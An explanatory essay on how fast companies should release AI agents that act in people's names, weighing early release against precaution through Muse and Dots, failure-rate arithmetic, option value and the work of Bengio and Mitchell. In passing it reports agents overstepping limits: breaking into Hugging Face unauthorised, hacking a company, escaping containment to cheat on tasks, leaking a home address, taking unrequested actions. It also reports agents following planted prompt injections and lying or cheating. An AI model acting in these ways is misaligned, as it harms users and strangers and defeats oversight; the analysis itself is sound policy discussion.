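# Moving fast or deploying responsibly: the debate over releasing AI agents that act in people's names

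## What "move fast and break things" meant, and what changed when software began to act for people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools towards a goal, with little or no step-by-step instruction. The agents that consumers can use in December 2026 send email, book travel, buy goods and negotiate prices, using the accounts of the people they work for. People disagree about how quickly companies should release such agents and how much the agents should do without asking. Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from an older debate about a motto that Facebook gave its engineers, "move fast and break things". The motto made sense for the kind of software those engineers were writing, and the reasons it did are a useful test of whether it makes sense for agents.

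### A motto for people who ran a website

In its early years Facebook got ahead of larger companies such as MySpace and Google by releasing updates quickly and tolerating a few bugs, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, explained this habit to investors in *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012), part of the company's February filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares to the public. He argued that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that moving fast lets a company build more and learn faster. He wrote, "If you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough," in a passage that CBS News reprinted in *CEO Zuckerberg*.

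Engineers have given two different accounts of what "break" meant. Andrew Bosworth, an early Facebook engineer who later became its chief technology officer, wrote about business risk in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*. He describes a hiker seeking the highest ground who climbs the tallest peak in view, then sees much higher mountains from the top. The hiker can camp there or go down into the valley to reach them. Facebook faced a similar choice when only college students could join. Opening the site to everyone might have driven the students away without attracting anyone else. In Bosworth's account, the company was risking its own good product, but he denied that this called for lower quality.

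In *Safer, Not Later*, the programmer Glyph (2023) is more concerned with how code reaches users. Glyph starts with boxed software, which had a new version about once a year, so programmers could spend months writing unstable code and then months repairing it. A website has no such cycle, because users receive the current version every time they refresh the page. Engineers trained on the old schedule found daily releases frightening, and after a bad one their companies tended to add sign-offs and freezes. Glyph describes a hypothetical freeze that begins with Fridays and extends to December, then to Halloween and Valentine's Day, until the company never releases anything.

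Glyph counters that some bugs appear only when people use the software, however thorough the testing, so delaying a release doesn't by itself reveal them. Glyph also argues that delay makes failures harder to trace, because many changes are released together, and that a team that has forgotten how to ship features quickly won't be able to ship repairs quickly either. That matters a great deal if the site goes down on the busiest shopping day of the year.

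In Glyph's reading, "move fast and break things" assumed that a team had first done the work that makes breakage safe. When a colleague asks to slow down, Glyph argues, the right response depends on why. If the change has a known fault, the team should finish it before release. If it carries a risk that the team has no defence against, they should stop and build one. They should go ahead only if the worry is a nervousness that nobody can put into words. Glyph concedes that people in the industry have used the motto to justify skipping tests and forcing releases past safety checks, and adds that it is "never okay to move fast and harm people".

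### Why breakage was cheap

Glyph's argument depends on the assumption that a company can reliably limit the damage from any one release. Three conditions made that roughly true of a website.

The company could reverse the change because its code ran on servers it controlled. In a rollback, engineers could return the site to a saved earlier version, which users got when they next refreshed the page. Often they could instead use a feature flag, a switch in the code, to turn off one new function and leave everything else running.

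The company also saw failures itself, through automatic error reports and monitoring dashboards that picked up crashes without anyone having to complain. Most of the damage stayed inside the company's own service. A photo failed to upload or a page would not load, which annoyed people, but little outside the service had changed by the time engineers fixed the problem.

None of these conditions held perfectly, even for Facebook. Outside developers built apps on its systems and, according to BuzzFeed News, complained that Facebook's updates broke those apps. At the company's 2014 developer conference, Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). Facebook promised developers that core functions such as its login would stay stable for at least two years, and that it would fix bugs within 48 hours of releasing new code to them.

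When Facebook gave up the old motto, at least officially, Zuckerberg's stated reason was that breaking things no longer helped the company move fast. *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) quotes him as saying that "we had to slow down to fix these bugs". In the same speech, he made the broader concession that Facebook's hacker culture had looked inward and was "not focused on the people we serve".

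Hoffmann, a scholar studying an archive of Zuckerberg's public statements, thought that the change did not address the more serious breakages. Facebook had repeatedly upended its users' understanding of who could see what. Her examples include the News Feed and Beacon, an advertising feature that showed users' activity on other websites to their friends. In spring 2010, the company made public a lot of information that users had posted as private. An executive responded that anyone uncomfortable with sharing should not share, but Hoffmann points out that those users had been comfortable sharing privately. She describes the pattern as three giant steps forward and one begrudging step back.

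Her criticism is hard to answer using the engineers' account. Facebook could restore an old privacy setting in minutes, but a person's employer would still know what the new setting had revealed. A dashboard would not have flagged a problem either, because the software was working as designed.

Zuckerberg brought back the first half of the motto, "move fast", in about 2022, as Meyer (2023) recounts in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*, a column on the rush to release chatbots. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had compared users to Hitler, and Google's Bard had made factual errors in its public demonstration. Meyer thought the rush was reckless but judged that the companies could undo the damage in these cases. That was a fair assessment of most cases involving a program that only produces text.

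### From answering to acting

A chatbot replies to messages. A wrong reply usually has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it.

An agent runs in a loop. The underlying model receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a browser, a mailbox and a means of payment, and outputs an instruction to one of those tools. Software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next instruction. The loop continues until the task is finished or the program stops to ask the user something. Each step can change something in the world before anyone has read the model's output.

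OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the agent might read the new price on the store's page, search the user's mail for the receipt, check the dates against the policy, and then fill in the form. If it misreads the date on the receipt, every later step uses the wrong date. A chatbot could have made the same mistake, but the user would have had to file the claim by hand on the store's website and would have had several chances to notice the error.

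The newer agents also do not wait for a question. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) contrasts the original ChatGPT, which people opened when they needed an answer, with agents that keep working in the background after the user closes the chat.

To do any of this, an agent has to act in the user's name, which first requires access to their accounts. Meta explains in *Introducing Muse*, the launch announcement for its agent, that users decide whether the agent may only read their email or may also send it. The agent can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe that hides the user's real card number by generating one that works only once.

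Someone who receives an email from a friend's address will normally assume that the friend wrote it and hold the friend to whatever it promises. OpenAI plans to give its agents their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). That could make it easier to tell an agent's messages from its user's. Businesses also care whether they are dealing with an agent or a person. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from shopping on its site on the grounds that the agent did not identify itself properly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

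### Muse and Dots

Two products brought agents of this kind to a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta, Facebook's parent company, launched Muse in the United States on 8 September for people aged 18 and over, ABC News reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse plans how to carry out a user's request and acts once authorised, according to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). Basic use is free, and each Muse runs on a separate computer in Meta's cloud. Meta wants people to give it errands and also large goals, such as selling a car for more money or getting a bill reduced.

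Zuckerberg told investment analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse. A quarter of them used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase came to more than $200. The number of people who set up an agent overstates how many keep using it, since many try it once. Internal data that The Information described in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a few weeks after the launch, showed just over 4 million people using Muse each week and just over 3 million giving it at least one instruction, which is still a very large trial of a product that spends money.

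OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and OpenAI offers plugins for over 4,000 apps. TechSpot reports that a Dot must get the user's approval before it buys anything. At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Forlini doesn't say how many people use Dots, so it is hard to compare their reach with that of Muse.

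Dots had a staged release, in which a developer gives a product to a small group first and lets more people in as evidence arrives. Pro subscribers got it in September, some Plus subscribers in November, and the rest in December. OpenAI told reporters that working with the first group had made Dots more reliable. But caution was not the only motive, and may not have been the main one. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons for the limited start: the heavy computing cost and the chance to learn how people would use the product. The company credits cheaper computing for the December expansion.

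### What a rollback cannot reach

Meta and OpenAI can still roll back their own software, as Facebook could, but a rollback does not undo what the program has already done. An email it sent yesterday stays in the recipient's inbox. The developer may not learn that anything went wrong, because a dashboard records a message that quotes the wrong price to a landlord as successfully sent. The mistake may harm the user or the landlord.

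The landlord in this example is a third party, someone affected by an agent's action who is neither its user nor its developer. Even ordinary tasks can involve third parties. Meta suggests that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party, and those friends may never have opened the app.

Some of an agent's mistakes are much harder to repair than others. A compensable action can't be erased, but someone can make up for it with a limited amount of money and effort. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the shop takes them back and refunds the money, and the loss is some postage and an afternoon. After an irreversible action, nobody can restore the earlier state. The standard example is telling a stranger where someone lives, which Muse did when it gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

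The debate is about how fast companies should release agents that act in people's names, and how freely those agents should act, given that some of their actions cannot be undone. One position is that companies should release agents early, because real use exposes faults that no laboratory test will find. A second is that companies should hold agents back until somebody has shown them to be safe, because the people whom their mistakes would harm have not all agreed to take part. A third is that an agent's freedom should depend on the action, with wide latitude where a mistake is easy to reverse and strict checks where it is not.

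## The case for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI releases successive AI systems early so that real use can guide the fixes, an approach it calls iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) to arrive in one sudden jump. Anyone who expects a jump has reason to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, and in 2019 OpenAI initially withheld a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. The company now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than the last. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

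In April 2026, Sam Altman restated OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but led the company to the policy, which he counts among the most important things it has figured out.

### Speed with safeguards, and opposition to precaution itself

People who favour early release disagree about how cautious it should be. OpenAI wants to release early with safeguards. Altman writes that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and that the company will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. OpenAI says it might offer a model only to trusted users or in a constrained environment if the model's risks outweighed its benefits.

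OpenAI has sometimes acted on this. In August 2026 it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold, according to its *When progress requires pacing*. It later halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns, a day before Altman unveiled Dots, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Dots came with a separate check that runs before an agent acts, one of the protections described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

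Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also rejects the idea that speed and safety compete, calling it "a false choice". He told a conference in September 2026 that a company should pause and fix a product if it notices the product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

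Mark Zuckerberg holds a similar view. He says Meta delayed Muse over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else to do the same. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* summarises a podcast interview in which he described some of Muse's protections. Muse starts with read-only access to a user's email. Separate programs watch for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message in the hope that an agent will follow them. These programs also trigger a human review before logins and payments. Zuckerberg resists a slowdown that others impose or coordinate. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he thinks each company should make sure its own technology is safe.

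Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, favors "permissionless innovation" over precaution as the starting point for policy. He believes society does best when inventors don't need prior approval. R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* quotes him contrasting this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position: experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. A passage that The Living Library reposted applies the same default to AI: unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, problems "can be addressed later".

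Thierer's argument is mainly about what governments should require, so a company could accept all of it and still test an agent for a year. But his rule puts the burden of proof on critics, which matters a great deal for agents because some of the relevant facts are very hard for anyone to establish before release.

### Failures too rare for a laboratory

The best argument for early release is that testing misses things, a point Glyph made about websites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Employees had limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It found that improving a model's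 results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Similarly, after OpenAI began offering GPT-3, an earlier model, to outside developers in 2020, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

Tests can miss a failure because nobody thought of the situation that causes it, or because there are too few tests.

Suppose an agent fails on any given action with probability p, and that each test is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

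(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can exclude only failure rates above 1 in 1,000 with about 95% confidence, because an agent that fails that often would still pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. Excluding a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

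Even an agent that fails once in a million actions can fail many times a day if enough people use it. About 2.5 million people use Muse daily. If each person's agent took 40 steps, counting every click, search and message, that would be 100 million actions and about 100 failures a day. The 40 is an assumption, but not a high one for a program that works around the clock.

| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to exclude a higher rate | Failures a day at 100 million actions |
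|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 |

At that volume, real use produces 3 million actions in about 43 minutes, which developers understandably find attractive. They could also run 3 million simulated tests, which would take a thousand computers ten or eleven days at five minutes per test. But somebody would have to judge whether the agent had passed each one, and a simulated shop or landlord behaves only in the ways its designers thought of. The bound applies to situations like those in the tests, and real customers keep producing new situations.

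This is a good argument for real use, but a much weaker one for releasing an agent to everybody at once. If the developer starts with 10,000 people whose agents also take 40 actions a day, they reach 3 million actions in seven and a half days, by which time a 1-in-a-million fault should have appeared about three times. If engineers then need 30 days to repair it, they can expect about 12 more failures in the small group. With 100 million actions a day, they could expect 3,000 in the same period. OpenAI's internal example was a smaller release, to its own staff, with monitoring and the ability to stop.

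The arithmetic also complicates any rule about the burden of proof. A developer who must show that the failure rate is below 1 in a million may be unable to do so without real users. Thierer's rule requires critics to identify a concrete threat, which is just as hard if the failure has not happened yet. When neither side can produce the evidence, the decision goes against whichever side has the burden of proof.

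### When nobody notices

Learning from use works only if the developer finds out about the failures, so it won't reveal a kind of failure that people never report. If people report only one failure in ten, 3 million actions without a complaint rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100,000, because the rule of three applies to reported failures. At 100 million actions a day, the agent could still be causing almost 1,000 failures daily.

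Failures that affect people other than the user are especially likely to go unreported. A user who gets the wrong shoes will complain, but a landlord who receives a false statement from a tenant's agent may not know that software wrote it, and has no app through which to tell the developer. Developers will therefore tend to hear about and fix the problems that bother users.

Zuckerberg's argument about market incentives has the same gap. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote in the post that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, so companies have a reason to make their agents better aligned. This is sound for agents that ignore or cheat their users, but the market gives a company little reason to fix an agent that gets its user a good deal by misleading someone else.

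Even when the developer learns of a fault, a rollback may come too late for the people affected. In November 2026, after Muse had taken actions that nobody asked for, Meta employees raised concerns that it could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to posts described in BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). A defender of early release could fairly point out that people spotted the possible fault about ten weeks after launch. If the employees were right, though, a fix would protect only messages that strangers had not already read.

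Muse's users chose to connect their accounts, even if few of them thought hard about the risks, but the people who had written to them never agreed to take part. Defenders can reply that everyone lives with risks from other people's choices, such as driving, and that society accepts these risks when they are small enough. This is true, but an early release is partly meant to find out how large the risk is. Until the company knows, nobody can tell those people whether it is a risk they would normally accept.

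### What a month of delay costs

Delaying an agent's release also harms people, who are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens to them. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg describes the benefits he thinks they would miss. Everyone would have an agent working around the clock on their health, career, finances and household, freeing time for things they enjoy. Students would get extra help now available only to those whose parents can pay. He also told a podcast interviewer that Muse would "make you money and save you money".

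His evidence is mostly personal. For example, his own agent plans his weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. None of these statements includes a figure for what a month of using an agent is worth, so any estimate has to start from a guess.

Suppose an agent saves each of 2.5 million daily users one hour a week. A 30-day delay would lose them about 10.7 million hours. If their agents take 100 million actions a day and fail once in a million, releasing on time causes about 3,000 failures over the same month. Even if the delay would have prevented every one of them, it would be worthwhile only if the average failure did more harm than losing about 3,600 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. Some failures could be that bad, but it's hard to believe the average one would be.

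With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however, there would be 3 million failures in the month, and delay would save time overall if the average failure took more than about 3.6 hours to sort out. A wrongly cancelled flight can easily take that long. A developer whose agent has passed 3,000 tests without a failure cannot tell which of these two cases applies. Users do lose time when a release is delayed, but that alone cannot settle the question while the failure rate is this uncertain.

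These totals also count an hour saved by a user and an hour lost by a stranger as if they cancelled out, even though users receive nearly all the direct benefits and some of the failures harm other people.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said at the conference where Huang spoke that companies are using perhaps "only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if progress froze. Although this is a reason to think that pausing work on more powerful models would sacrifice less than it seems, it gives little support for holding back agents based on existing models, since agents are one way people might get the unused value.

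### Small steps and large ones

OpenAI also argues that gradual releases give everyone else time to adjust. Altman writes that society has to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this can't happen in a vacuum. Amazon, for example, had to decide whether to let Muse shop on its site, and OpenAI decided to give its agents their own email addresses. Shops and banks would have had little reason to work through such questions before agents were available. If developers kept agents in the laboratory for five years and then released very capable ones, those institutions would have to learn everything at once.

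The argument is persuasive if the steps are small. OpenAI believes they are because it sees AI progress as continuous. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them. OpenAI itself says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Altman expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict as they advance.

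Steady progress in the underlying model can still produce a large change for the public. A model that is slightly better at using a browser may be the first one good enough to be trusted with a credit card, and its mistakes can then lead to bad purchases. This also makes GPT-2 a weak precedent. The fears about it may well have been misplaced, but it could only generate text, not take actions such as sending email.

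Adaptation also depends on the time between releases. Altman says that society and technology "co-evolve" and that this "requires time". But more than 10 million people set up a Muse within about six weeks. If the purpose of releasing early is to let institutions adjust, the company should be willing to wait until they have adjusted before it gives the agent more freedom.

### Leaving the field to others

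A developer that delays release may lose its place to a less careful one. Zuckerberg makes a geopolitical version of this argument in his essay. He writes that even a two-month lead in AI is very valuable, and that any policy that delays American model releases by a month could help foreign competitors get ahead.

He also worries about centralisation of the technology, which he said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) concerned him more than any of the specific risks that others were discussing. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. As an example, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when the law is against them. That advantage would disappear if everyone had such a lawyer.

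This version of the argument applies quite well to agents. Withholding them from the public would not stop large landlords and insurers from buying capable software, so it could leave ordinary people to bargain against machines on their own. But the example works because the two lawyers are opponents who check each other, and giving everyone an agent does not create a similar check on accidents. If my agent sends your address to a stranger, having your own agent doesn't protect you.

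Any company can also claim to be the careful one. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. If every developer assumes that its rivals are worse, even a developer that should not hurry has a reason to do so.

A company that delays a release does not always lose out to competitors, either. By Zuckerberg's own account, Meta held Muse back, and it still attracted millions of users within weeks. Competition with foreign developers is mainly over the underlying models, which a company can keep improving before it lets its shopping agent send email. Even for models, Zuckerberg writes that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may lead to safer solutions.

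## The case for holding agents back until they are shown to be safe

People who want developers to hold agents back mostly object to high autonomy rather than to agents themselves. They disagree about how much autonomy is too much and what evidence should persuade a developer or government to allow more.

### Five levels of control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against developing systems that write and run their own code. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They sorted programs built on AI models into five levels, according to how many decisions people leave to the model.

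| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | A person |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | A person decides how each function works, the system decides when to use it |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | A person decides what the program does, the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | A person decides which functions exist, the system decides which to use, when and how |
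| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy and argues that nobody should build the fifth, a system that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that books a flight by choosing among tools its developer supplied is on the fourth level. The paper would allow it, because a person still decides which tools exist.

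To reach this conclusion, they collected marketing material, industry surveys, news reports and research on agents, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or threaten. More autonomy could help or hurt some values, such as efficiency. They concluded that the risk to privacy, safety and security rises as people hand over control.

One reason to hold agents back is that mistakes accumulate when nobody checks the steps in between. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors go uncaught, it will complete a 40-step task correctly only about two times in three. Steps that are harmless separately can also combine into something harmful. An agent might reasonably give a buyer the user's address, or mention that the user is away until Monday, but a buyer who learns both knows when the house will be empty.

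Guardrails also become weaker. On the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes its own code may find a route that no rule covers. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

The reasoning is careful, but the paper doesn't measure how often agents at each level fail. The levels are also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. A third-level program with access to a bank account could empty it, while a program that writes its own code on an isolated computer can hurt almost nobody. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, usually inside a restricted environment, and it is unclear whether the authors would forbid them.

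Mitchell and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously because of the bank-account problem. By October 2026, shopping was the most common use of Muse. Meta's single-use card numbers and OpenAI's approval step may limit the damage from a bad purchase, but they don't measure how often an agent will attempt one.

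The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example strongly supports requiring human approval for actions that could start a war, but it is a much weaker argument for requiring approval of routine actions such as buying a train ticket.

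### Bengio's case against agency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, worries more about the goals an agent pursues than about whether it writes code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to agency itself, the ability to change the world to achieve a goal.

People find it hard to state a goal completely. If someone tells an agent to get the lowest possible rent, lying to the landlord may work well, and nobody can list in advance every method the agent should rule out. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a milder form of the problem, in which fully specifying what the user wants gets harder as the agent has more freedom and its surroundings are less predictable.

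Even when an agent is trained on the right goal, it can learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in every test. An agent trained only on honest shops might learn to follow any instruction on a web page, which works until it meets a dishonest page. Bengio and colleagues also argue that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any goal, so an agent may acquire them without anyone intending it to.

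In September 2026, Bengio added in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a larger model trained for longer gets better at finding actions that achieve its goals. He offers this as part of a set of hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour could become more severe as agents become more capable. Fixing many small failures in one model would also teach a developer less about the next than OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment assumes.

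Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, which they call Scientist AI, that has no goals to pursue in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. Scientists could use it as a research tool, and developers could use it to check an agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms, and block it if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. For example, if the limit for exposing private information were 1% and the estimate for an email were 3%, Scientist AI would block the email.

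Bengio's proposal allows for agents as long as a more trustworthy system supervises them. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, and the reliability of such a guardrail depends on the accuracy of its estimates. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such systems. Canada and Germany awarded it C$300 million in September 2026, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

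Much of the paper concerns systems more capable than people, so its argument is hard to apply to an agent that buys shoes. But milder versions of the dangers it describes have become harder to dismiss. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors had written their paper. Nobody had authorised the breach. Bengio told the AFP news agency that autonomous action of this kind was the central threat, according to RTL Today.

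### Information that nobody can take back

The privacy argument applies whether or not agents have goals of their own. Even an agent that does exactly what its user wants needs access to a great deal of information, much of it about other people.

In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaigning organisation Privacy International looks at an earlier OpenAI agent that could connect to a user's email, calendar and files. The organisation worries that such tools will create new sets of data about people, access and share existing data on an unprecedented scale, and store it where the user cannot reach it. Agents are more useful when they have more data, so companies will be tempted to make the controls easier to click through.

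OpenAI had told that agent's users they were "always in control". Privacy International found that the company left many of the trade-offs to the user. A setting that let OpenAI train its models on individual customers' data was on by default, so people who objected had to find it and turn it off. The organisation thinks training should require the user's agreement first. It also asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer, who don't choose the settings.

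Privacy International asks companies to move "with great care" and doesn't call for a ban, but its findings support delaying an agent's release until problems visible in its design are fixed. Anyone with access to the design can check which permissions the agent requests, where it stores data and which settings are on by default. A company doesn't need millions of users to learn these things, so it has little excuse for releasing the agent first and fixing them later.

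### Demands for evidence in 2026

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered after the summer's incidents, Bengio called for developers to prove to independent experts that neither training nor releasing a system would be dangerous. He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine and aviation, and to require liability insurance. According to Bengio, Sam Altman, whose company defends early release, gave a very similar speech at the same meeting.

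*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) goes further. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote it in October after a report of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic. He argues that companies should remove agents from sale until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. The comparison is imperfect, but it helps show what is missing. Engineers know what working brakes do and can check a repair on a test track, whereas nobody has agreed on a similar test for an agent that can go anywhere on the internet. A recall would also affect products that millions of people already use, and some of them would have to make other arrangements for tasks the agent had been handling.

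Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity specialist, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust Muse or Dots with his email or bank details. He thinks the companies rushed them out without enough security. He advises consumers to be discreet about what they share, which protects people who follow the advice but does less for someone whose friend connects an agent to a mailbox containing their messages.

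Withholding a product from the public has limits too. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. Some of the agents that Bengio described to the Security Council had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, which a rule about when customers may have an agent would not have prevented.

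### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a similar choice in the management of wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming now or later. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but it doesn't yet know whether the forest's plants contain valuable genetic information. If it waits, it can still clear the land next year, but it couldn't restore the original forest by then if it cleared the land now.

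In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision maker will learn more later. An analyst who compares only the average benefits of clearing land and preserving it will miss this value.

The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose an agent will yield benefits worth 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it will yield no benefits and do irreversible damage worth 100. If the developer waits one period, testing will show whether the agent is safe.

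Release now: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4

Wait one period: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up an average of 8 in benefits and avoids an average of 20 in damage, for a net gain of 12. But if the developer could stop the harm after one period, with a total loss of 20, releasing now would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, which is more than waiting would be worth.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula for the value of keeping the option open. It is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the best average result of choosing before:

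Option value = E[max(release, don't release)] − max(E[release], E[don't release])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes, and both terms refer to the second period. A developer who knows by then whether the agent is safe releases it only if it is, and gets 8 on average. One who still doesn't know would average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 by releasing, so does better not to release and gets 0. The option value is therefore 8. It can never be negative, because the developer can always ignore the information.

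In this example, releasing now would have produced a loss on average, so the developer had good reason not to do it even without the theory. The theory matters more when immediate release looks worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 12%, releasing now is worth 5.6, but waiting is worth 8.8.

| | Irreversible harm costing 100 | Harm stopped at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of releasing now, at a 20% chance of harm | −4 | 12 |
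| Value of waiting one period | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of harm below which releasing now is better | about 9% | about 33% |

Nobody knows the real numbers, but the OECD notes that waiting can still help when the probabilities are unknown, because the decision maker may learn them. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same may well be true of agents, since a developer that ignores harm to strangers will get the answer wrong however carefully it considers when to release.

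### When waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth by waiting. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because of this learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the original assumption "independent learning," meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land.

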